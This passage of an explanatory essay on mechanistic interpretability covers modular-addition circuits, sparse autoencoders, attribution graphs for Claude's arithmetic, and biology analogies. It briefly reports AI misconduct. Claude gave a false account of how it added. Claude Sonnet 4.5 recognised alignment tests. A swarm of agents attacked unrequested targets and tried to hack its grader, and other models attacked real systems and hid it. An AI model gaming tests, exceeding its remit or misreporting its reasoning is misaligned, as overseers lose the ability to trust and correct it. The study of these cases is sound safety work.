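| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but modulo 113 that answer would beat the next best by only 0.0015. The closest wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding a few frequencies together widens the gap. The trained network used five of the 56 available, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

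With a suitable weight for each frequency, this formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. The remaining 5% seems to have been noise, because the loss on new pairs fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's. The network did no better than guessing when they removed the five frequencies, and it improved slightly when they removed all the others.

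### Clocks and pizzas

A slightly different network seemed to add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock. They studied addition modulo 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed to give the two numbers equal weight. The Clock needs variable attention to multiply sines and cosines, so the second network needed another method.

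It takes the average of the two points on the circle, which usually lies somewhere inside. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza, because the regions around the lines look like slices. Its scores have an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

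The factor is the average's distance from the centre. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, with $k=1$, it is 0.62, so the correct answer, 1, still scores highest by a reasonable margin. For 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other, it is only 0.22. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network got 33% of pairs right with one circle and 91% with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

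Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it between the two methods. Some networks seemed to run several versions at once, and a few used no circles. This suggests that an explanation of one network may not apply to the next.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later found more in common between the networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from suitable remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 13. A prime can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each frequency still favours a group of answers, and only the right answer belongs to all the groups. They found this scheme in transformers and in simpler networks without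 attention, with up to four layers.

They also proved that a network needs few frequencies. If it has $m$ frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads all $n-1$ others by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

For an even chance of a lead of more than $0.1m$, four frequencies are enough modulo 113, and 12 are enough modulo a million.

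In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the signals entering the neurons for a given frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

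This does not make the original formula for the scores wrong. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had already explained why Pizza networks can produce scores like the Clock's. These networks also use circles with twice the main frequencies, where numbers that were opposite each other land on the same point, and this compensates for the weak pairs. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that in other networks, working modulo 31, adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula explained at most another 0.12% of the variance in scores, compared with 19% for artificial Pizza scores. The formula for the output has therefore held since 2023, although the explanation of the steps leading to it has changed. Even in this case, predicting a network's output well did not guarantee a correct explanation of how the network computed it.

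### What the neurons contribute

For some time nobody could say how the layer of neurons did its part. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the layer and what comes out, and Zhong and colleagues had checked its behaviour by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that in Pizza networks the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase $\phi$, a shift around the circle. Its effect on the output has a phase of $2\phi$. With very many neurons at evenly spread phases, the sum would become an integral:

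$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\left[0,\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the earlier score, apart from the constant. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, so no neuron carries out a distinct step of the algorithm. Losing one should only make the estimate a little less accurate. The same pattern appeared in another 150 transformers.

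He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training produces this arrangement. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. For a simplified network, they proved that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-matched phases grows much faster than the others until it dominates the neuron. Biologists have no comparable account of how the feed-forward loops in *E. coli* arose.

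Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime looked much less orderly, because they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to how researchers labelled the numbers in their analysis. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore means multiplying $3^2$ by $3^3$, which gives $3^5$, or 5. When researchers label each number by its exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding these exponents on a circle. An analyst using the original labels could reasonably have concluded that the network had no simple explanation.

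### More features than neurons

In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers think this is mainly because of superposition. Suppose that two neurons have to store three features. Each feature can have its own pattern of activity, with the patterns 120° apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

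The next layer reads a feature by multiplying the activity by that feature's pattern, adding up the results and replacing negative values with zero. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active together, each comes out at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as features rarely occur together, and most subjects in text are rare. But the first neuron takes part in all three patterns, so nobody could work out what it does by looking at it alone.

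Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features. The basic form computes feature strengths $f$ from a layer's activity $x$, then rebuilds the activity as $\hat x$:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps most features at zero. In October 2023, researchers used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

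An autoencoder describes what is in a layer, but not what the layer does with it. A transcoder instead predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. The version in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) lets each feature contribute to its own layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the activity entering layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of its neurons, then

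$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell\right),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. One feature can then do what a chain of similar features would otherwise do over several layers, which leaves analysts with shorter paths to follow.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in 2024. For a single prompt, they drew an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each active feature adds to the input of others. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

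$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection on that prompt.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One finds the rough size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | one is near 36, the other near 60 | one ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Looking up the combination | "near 36" plus "near 60" | "ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" |
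| Result | the sum is near 92 | the sum ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the rough size of the inputs, the first route weakened and the second did not change. When they suppressed the features that combine 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five.

The same feature for 6 and 9 also became active outside arithmetic problems, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The researchers had found the feature on a quite different prompt, so this is good evidence that it has a stable role.

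Claude's account of the calculation was wrong. When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as taught in school. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. Claude had learned to add and to describe addition from different pressures in training, and nothing had forced its description to match its method.

Ameisen and colleagues then looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found that most of the connections between the features for addition made sense, and that almost no feature represented the full answer until the last layers. They also related their features to work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number by its size and by its remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100. Parts of a commercial model may therefore add much as the tiny networks do, although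 some features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

Other graphs contain a wiring pattern also found in cells. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Texas supported the answer "Austin" both directly and through features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues recognised this as a coherent feed-forward loop, one of Alon's motifs. As in *E. coli*, the wiring didn't establish what the loop was for. An intervention gave more useful evidence. When they replaced the features for Texas with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

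### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement of a method they built. The cases they published were successes, and they wrote that even in these they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

Attention is a large part of what is missing, because the method takes the attention pattern on each prompt as given. A graph can therefore show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which of three years the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature that marked option B, but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

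The transcoder also misses some of what the neurons do. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, with about 235 features active on each token (a word or part of one). Ameisen and colleagues ran a stricter test on a smaller, 18-layer model by replacing its neurons with a transcoder. The test excluded the easiest tokens, and the altered model chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases.

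When researchers draw a graph, they add the missing activity back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. These nodes guarantee that the substitute's output matches the real model's exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer, so long causal chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones.

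Sometimes most of the nodes are error nodes. When a user asked Claude for malicious software in deliberately garbled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them. They often had to combine similar features by hand before a graph made sense, and choosing which ones to combine is partly subjective.

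### When simpler methods do as well

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activity, whose weights are learned from labelled examples to separate two classes. The probes did better, including on kinds of request not in the training examples, and the team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

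Probes can only be used to detect things that people already know how to label, while sparse autoencoders might reveal things they hadn't thought of. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against using autoencoders for detection than against using them for exploration. In the auditing games, however, exploring with them helped only occasionally.

Autoencoders may not be necessary for finding small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's ordinary neurons describe its computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Because neurons are the model's own parts, using them introduces no reconstruction error, but someone still has to work out what each neuron in a circuit does. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than neurons and gave more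 complete graphs. The two results are compatible, because Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features rather than transcoder features, and used a different measure.

Anthropic has kept using both the features and the graphs. Its May *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe how a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether changing the feature will change the model's behaviour. The June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new kind of sparse autoencoder that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation.

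### Training a network to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train language models whose circuits would be less tangled from the start. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task. Averaged over their tasks, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

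Deleting one of these small circuits while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance. Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits for XOR had passed a less strict test, which only required them to compute XOR on their own.

A model of a given size predicts text less well when more of its weights are zero. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. A sparse model could still help explain an ordinary, dense one. The team trained some sparse models alongside an existing dense model, using linear maps called bridges to translate activity between the two. The training requires a mixture of layers from both models to predict text well, which encourages the sparse model to compute similar things at similar stages.

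*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model used for comparison. A weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining the weight itself covers more than explaining its role in one task.

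### Larger models in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that covers far more of a model's behaviour than a single graph but explains it in less detail. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words some internal activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the lens uses the average effect of a small change in it on the final layer:

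$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

The method averages over a thousand prompts and produces a ranked list of words for each layer and token. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, for example, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

When researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. However, most of the model's features are not in this set. The lens shows what the model is representing at some point, but not how that representation was computed, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. The lens has still been useful. For example, in a model trained to score highly with a flawed reward model, the lists contained "reward" and "bias".

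Two-digit addition is probably still the broadest behaviour whose mechanism Anthropic's papers trace in any detail in a commercial model. It is much harder to say what share of such a model's computation people can explain. A reconstruction error of 21.7% leaves 78.3% reconstructed, but someone still has to interpret the features and follow their connections before that part is understood. Pruning a graph to a tenth of its nodes typically loses another 20% of the behaviour it explains, and published diagrams are simpler still.

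Programs do much of the routine work, such as tracing and pruning the graphs, and language models help rate how interpretable the features are. In the 2025 studies, people labelled and grouped the important features, which usually took one or two hours per graph, not counting any checks. Each graph explains the choice of one token, so at that rate an answer of a thousand tokens would take a person at least a thousand hours. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this work, suggests that AI may have to help make sense of longer texts. AI agents already run entire investigations in auditing games, though mostly by questioning the model.

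### How much each kind of network has yielded

| Grade | Modular addition | 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Weight-sparse transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the parts that matter | Achieved: a few frequencies, and the rest can go | Partly: the main features, with error nodes left over | Achieved for simple tasks |
| Giving the parts roles | Achieved, after several revisions | Achieved for the two main routes | Achieved for many neurons and single weights |
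| Predicting behaviour | 95% of the variance in scores | The general effect of several interventions | The isolated circuits do their tasks |
| Knowing the physical mechanism | Known: arithmetic | Known: arithmetic | Known: arithmetic |
| Setting bounds | Proved for the neurons of some networks | None | None |

Yip and colleagues derived the bounds for modular addition by using the integral to limit how far the neurons' combined output can be from the ideal curve. They counted a bound as meaningful if the possible error was smaller than the quantity itself, a modest standard. A computer can also test such a network on every pair of numbers, but the proof takes less work, which would matter for a task with too many inputs to test.

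*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies the same idea to small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The better the researchers understood a network, the shorter they could make a proof of its minimum accuracy. This also gives a way to grade explanations, since a wrong or incomplete one supports only a weak guarantee. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and over several steps the errors add up until the guarantee is weak.

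No one can test a language model on every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Guaranteeing the model's behavior on all of them would require a proof, and a proof based on an attribution graph would have to assume the worst case for every error node.

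## What does the record in hardware and biology imply for neural networks?

Researchers can trace only a small part of what a commercial language model does, and they disagree about whether a full explanation is a sensible goal. Cells and evolved circuits are the closest precedents. In *Book Review*, Wentworth cites circuits that biologists have explained as evidence that evolved systems need not be opaque, and he meant this to apply to trained networks as well as cells.

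### From cells to networks

Wentworth originally argued that organisms and deep neural networks are opaque because nobody designed them for people to understand. Since the same argument covers both, a good counterexample in biology also weakens it for networks.

His first piece of evidence against it is the motifs, which show that gene networks don't look random. His second is that some jobs are so hard to do reliably that only a few designs work, and people can understand those designs.

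Sensing a substance outside the cell is one such job, because the number of receptors varies by chance. If receptors only switched signal molecules on, a cell with 20% more receptors would register a signal 20% stronger. In many cells, the receptor both switches the signal molecules on and switches them off, at rates that depend on whether it has bound the substance. Let $x$ be the share of signal molecules that are on, $R$ the number of receptors, and $a$ and $d$ the rates at which one receptor switches molecules on and off. Then

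$$\frac{dx}{dt}=R\,\bigl[a(1-x)-d\,x\bigr],\qquad x^{*}=\frac{a}{a+d}$$

The number of receptors affects how fast the cell reaches the steady level $x^{*}$, but not the level itself, because each receptor also undoes its own work.

In another case, researchers searched by computer for ways that tissues could form the right pattern even if some cells make too much or too little of a signal. Only a few small regions of the search space contained solutions, and those solutions all used a similar mechanism. If most hard jobs are like this, any successful search will end at one of the few designs that work, so it hardly matters that evolution and gradient descent search without foresight.

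### What readers of the review objected

One reader pointed out that a textbook collects mechanisms researchers already understand, so it can't show how many others are opaque. Wentworth replied that some systems will remain unexplained until biology is finished, but that this doesn't make them opaque. People can prove that a system is understandable by understanding it, but failing to understand it never proves that it is opaque, although failure is better evidence when many capable people have tried hard. He added that he had called many systems in several fields hopelessly opaque and had been wrong about most of them.

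His record is weak evidence, because a verdict that something can't be explained can be disproved by an explanation but never confirmed. Sets of cases that nobody chose for their clarity are better evidence. Ten years after biologists built the minimal cell, 40 of its 438 proteins still have no suggested function. Anthropic's researchers felt that their graphs gave them real insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

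The argument that few designs work largely avoids this objection, since a computer search also covers designs that nobody has explained. But the argument applies only to jobs that few designs can do. Even a tiny network trained to compute XOR contained 85 circuits that could each do the job. Wentworth's examples from cells all have to work despite noise or varying amounts of protein, which may be why so few designs work. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to keep working when its weights vary, so it may leave many more designs available.

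Another reader objected that biologists' maps look simpler than the cells because they contain only the links biologists have found, and loops and complicated connections are harder to find. This is at least partly right, since laboratory tests have supported some links missing from the map of *E. coli*. The objection doesn't apply directly to a neural network, where every connection is recorded in the file. But the tools for reading networks can introduce a similar bias, as attribution graphs do when they leave out the reasons for attention patterns.

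A third reader accepted that apparently pointless parts of cells have a purpose, but said that this didn't make the cells simple. In kinetic proofreading, for example, the ribosome binds a molecule, spends energy on a side reaction and then pauses. The delay is useful because wrong molecules fall off sooner than right ones. But selection keeps whatever helps, so we should expect parts with a purpose even in a hopelessly tangled system. Wentworth answered that he did mean the stronger claim, and that finding a purpose is a step towards understanding a mechanism.

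The receptor supports his view, because its explanation fits on one line. The counts of wiring patterns are weaker support. As another reader remarked, programmers call code spaghetti because its parts depend on one another in complicated ways, not because it is random.

Wentworth also took seriously the possibility that some behaviour has no short description, as the omnigenic model suggests may be true of height. If the shortest program that reproduces an organism's behaviour were too long for a human brain, a printout of it would look like thousands of pages of noise. He accepted that opaque systems exist, and mentioned cryptography. He felt that cell circuits are visibly different from pseudorandom number generators, programs whose output looks random, but said nobody had a useful definition of the difference.

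Evolution and training both proceed mostly by small improvements, which may help explain why the systems they produce can be partly understood. Cryptographers design a good cipher so that a nearly correct key works no better than a wrong one, so small improvements cannot lead to the right key. A trained network is therefore unlikely to resemble a cipher throughout. A complete description of it may still be long, because a language model stores many facts, such as people's dates of birth, that follow from no rule and would have to be listed individually. But the mechanisms that use those facts could be few enough to explain.

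### Three kinds of system compared

| | Circuits evolved on chips | Gene networks | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to every part | All configuration bits, but few internal voltages | All gene sequences, but few reaction rates | All weights and activations |
| Exact copies | Of the configuration, not the chip | Of the DNA, not the cell | Of the whole network |
| Cost of an experiment | Seconds to test a change, but probes can upset the circuit | Laboratory work on living cells | One run of a program |
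| Hidden physics | Yes | Yes, and proteins of unknown function | None in the arithmetic |
| Number of parts | 32 cells in the tone detector | 473 genes in the minimal cell | Up to billions of weights or more |
| Variety of behaviour | One task | Growth, repair and responses to surroundings | In language models, almost any task with text |
| Freedom to remake it for clarity | Yes, by scoring on several chips | Limited | Yes, with some loss of performance |

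Neural networks have the advantage in most rows of the table, but their size and variety may outweigh it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that the company had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Spending one minute on each of a billion concepts would take a person about 1,900 years without a break. Experiments on neural networks are easy to run, but that helps only if programs also do most of the interpreting.

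Neural networks avoid one of the worst problems in evolved hardware, which is dependence on hidden physics. Copies of the tone detector's logic did not work without the unknown physical effect that the original relied on. A neural network consists of specified arithmetic, so any computer that carries out the same operations gets the same output, apart from small differences in rounding. If rounding matters, an analyst can include the rule for it. Gradient descent also uses only calculated numbers, so a network can't come to depend on stray capacitance as Thompson's circuit did. When part of a network remains unexplained, researchers already have the numbers but don't yet know how to interpret them.

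The evolved radio has a much closer counterpart in neural networks. The radio's score rewarded a steady signal regardless of where the signal came from, and AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of unwanted behaviour fell to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them.

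*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) mentions a more serious case. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Just as Layzell could not have explained his radio without mentioning the computers in the room, an explanation of these agents has to include the grader and the systems they could reach. Nobody could learn about these from the weights alone.

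### Borrowing methods from biology and hardware

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who helped start mechanistic interpretability, compared neural networks with organisms in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He called the comparisons speculative and biased towards his own work. The circuit for dogs' heads facing different ways in an image-recognition network resembles a toggle switch found in gene networks. In another recurring pattern, or motif, several neurons detect the same shape at different angles, so an explanation of one covers the others. Olah reported that this can make some circuits up to 50 times simpler. But the usual methods for finding motifs assume that most pairs of parts are not connected, which is not true of ordinary neural networks.

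Clamping a cell on Thompson's chip corresponds to ablating a neuron. Both methods can miss parts whose loss matters only in combination, like some cells in the tone detector. In language models, other components can compensate for a missing one. Nanda's team lists this self-repair among the obstacles to a full explanation.

Thompson could hold a logic cell at 0 or 1, its two normal outputs, but a neuron has no obvious "off" setting. If a neuron's activity normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 removes both the information it carries and a constant that later layers rely on. Researchers therefore often replace the activity with an average. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes a stricter version that uses the average over all kinds of training text. An average over examples of the task alone could pass on information about the task and make an incomplete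 circuit look complete.

The ancestors that helped Thompson and Layzell correspond to checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Naomi Saphra wants the field to learn from evolutionary biology. She adapted a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Frank objects that Dobzhansky's remark about evolution leaves out how the trial-and-error learning works. This learning process is easier to study in networks because researchers know the training rule and can restart training from a checkpoint with one thing changed.

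But comparing neighbouring checkpoints rarely isolates a cause as neatly as comparing the tone detector's ancestors, which differed by only a few mutations. A single training step can change almost every weight slightly, so the difference between two checkpoints may be as hard to interpret as the network itself.

AI researchers also compare models, much as biologists compare species. Olah likens features that appear in many networks to products of convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins. Every image network he had studied contained neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Related species may share a trait because they inherited it, but networks trained from separate random starting points have no common ancestor. A feature shared by such networks is therefore better evidence that the task favours it, although similar architecture or training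 data could also be the cause.

Biologists can find important DNA by looking for sequences that have stayed similar in two species, as Davidson's group did. Researchers can't find important weights in separately trained networks this way, because those networks have no corresponding weights inherited from a common ancestor.

### The case against explaining models from the bottom up

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI researchers should start from larger patterns rather than the smallest parts, as scientists usually do when they explain complex systems. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

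They also argue that a short explanation of an advanced model will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for someone to keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such an explanation captured everything the model did, a much smaller model could presumably do the same job.

Their third argument is the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried different text. Explaining how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performs one task took months, and the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

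The argument about size is a convincing objection to explaining a whole model in one paragraph, but biologists don't explain a whole cell that way either. They have thousands of papers and look up the circuit they need. The argument is much weaker against explanations of single behaviours, since the rule Claude uses to add 36 and 59 is short even though the model has a great many weights.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability research so far "roughly nonexistent". Christopher Potts disagrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, giving examples in which looking inside networks led to better ones, starting with a leading image classifier in 2013. These examples show that the research has been useful for improving performance, but they don't concern safety.

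Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer an alternative, representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks and his colleagues have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Biologists can study both overall patterns and individual parts. Verd and colleagues, for example, explained the fly's gap genes through patterns over time, but found the circuits responsible by removing genes one by one. *Interpretability through two lenses* likewise treats a biologist's search for pathways and a physicist's search for simple principles as complementary.

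### Ambitious and pragmatic programmes

Gao wants researchers to keep trying to understand networks completely. He compares testing a model's behaviour to adding print statements to a faulty program, where each statement reveals only a little and together they can mislead. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's, so he values knowing why a safety method works more than evidence that it works now.

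Gao thinks progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. That explanation did not cover the layers of neurons. His team has since explained tasks of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The two results are not directly comparable, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand. He also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

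One objection to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is that no person could hold all the detail of an AI system in mind. Looking up only the relevant part wouldn't solve the problem, because one would also have to show that the rest of the system doesn't change the answer. Gao says that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify the attempt.

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about where most researchers should put their effort. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a layer's activity using few features. They later decided that they had learned little from these scores about whether the method was useful. They now start with a practical problem, try the simplest method first and check whether it works.

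Their main example is the work that followed the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, then subtracted it. If $h_{\text{test}}$ and $h_{\text{real}}$ are the model's activity on the two prompts, the method in outline is

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(h_{\text{test}}-h_{\text{real}})$$

where $h$ is the activity during an alignment test and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of unwanted behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, and the researchers did not need to know how the model recognised tests. Nanda's team warns that in work like this it is hard to be sure that a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

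Gao's argument about future systems still matters, because a method that works without anyone knowing why may stop working on the next model without warning. Nanda's team accepts that full explanation is worth some effort, so the dispute is largely about how many researchers should work on it.

### A target for 2027 and a change of priorities

In 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that something like an MRI scan for AI would exist within five to ten years. The 2027 goal doesn't require fully explaining a model, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body. But in published tests, interpretability is still far from meeting that goal. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or changed a model's internal activity added little to ordinary questioning, even on the models where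 they helped most.

Amodei had changed his position by September 2026, when he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Ball describes the change as a real reversal. Amodei's reasons included the attack by the swarm of agents and the fact that AI systems had begun to help build their successors. He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had been premature, because studying the risks of that year's models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The same doubt applies to drawing conclusions about language models from *E. coli*.

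On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in its priorities. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into components. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels.

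This brings Anthropic closer to Nanda's team, but for somewhat different reasons. Nanda's team was disappointed with progress towards full explanation, while Lindsey stresses that the need has become more urgent. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also has to investigate cases in which its models attacked real systems or tried to cover up what they had done. The change in priorities is therefore only weak evidence that full explanation is impossible.

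There is still interest in more ambitious work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in late 2026 about buying or working with the interpretability company Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argues that neural networks may be easier to read than people thought.

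### How much understanding does safety need?

Different safety problems require different levels of understanding. A system that flags harmful requests only has to predict which ones are harmful, and DeepMind's linear probes could do this without anyone knowing the role of each neuron. Finding out why a model attacked a real system requires knowing which parts or circumstances mattered in that case. Guaranteeing that a model will never do this requires a bound on its behavior.

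Some bounds on a system's behavior can be established with little understanding of its mechanism. Thompson and Layzell could make their reset argument without knowing what stored the length of a pulse. Many language models have a similar reset, because their weights stay fixed during use and each new conversation starts without the activity of the last. Whatever the mechanism, an error in that activity can't build up from one conversation to the next. This bound no longer holds if the model can save notes for later conversations or exchange messages with other agents, and it doesn't limit what can happen within one conversation.

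Testing can also give a statistical bound. If a model fails independently with probability $p$ on each test, the chance of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That could still mean up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

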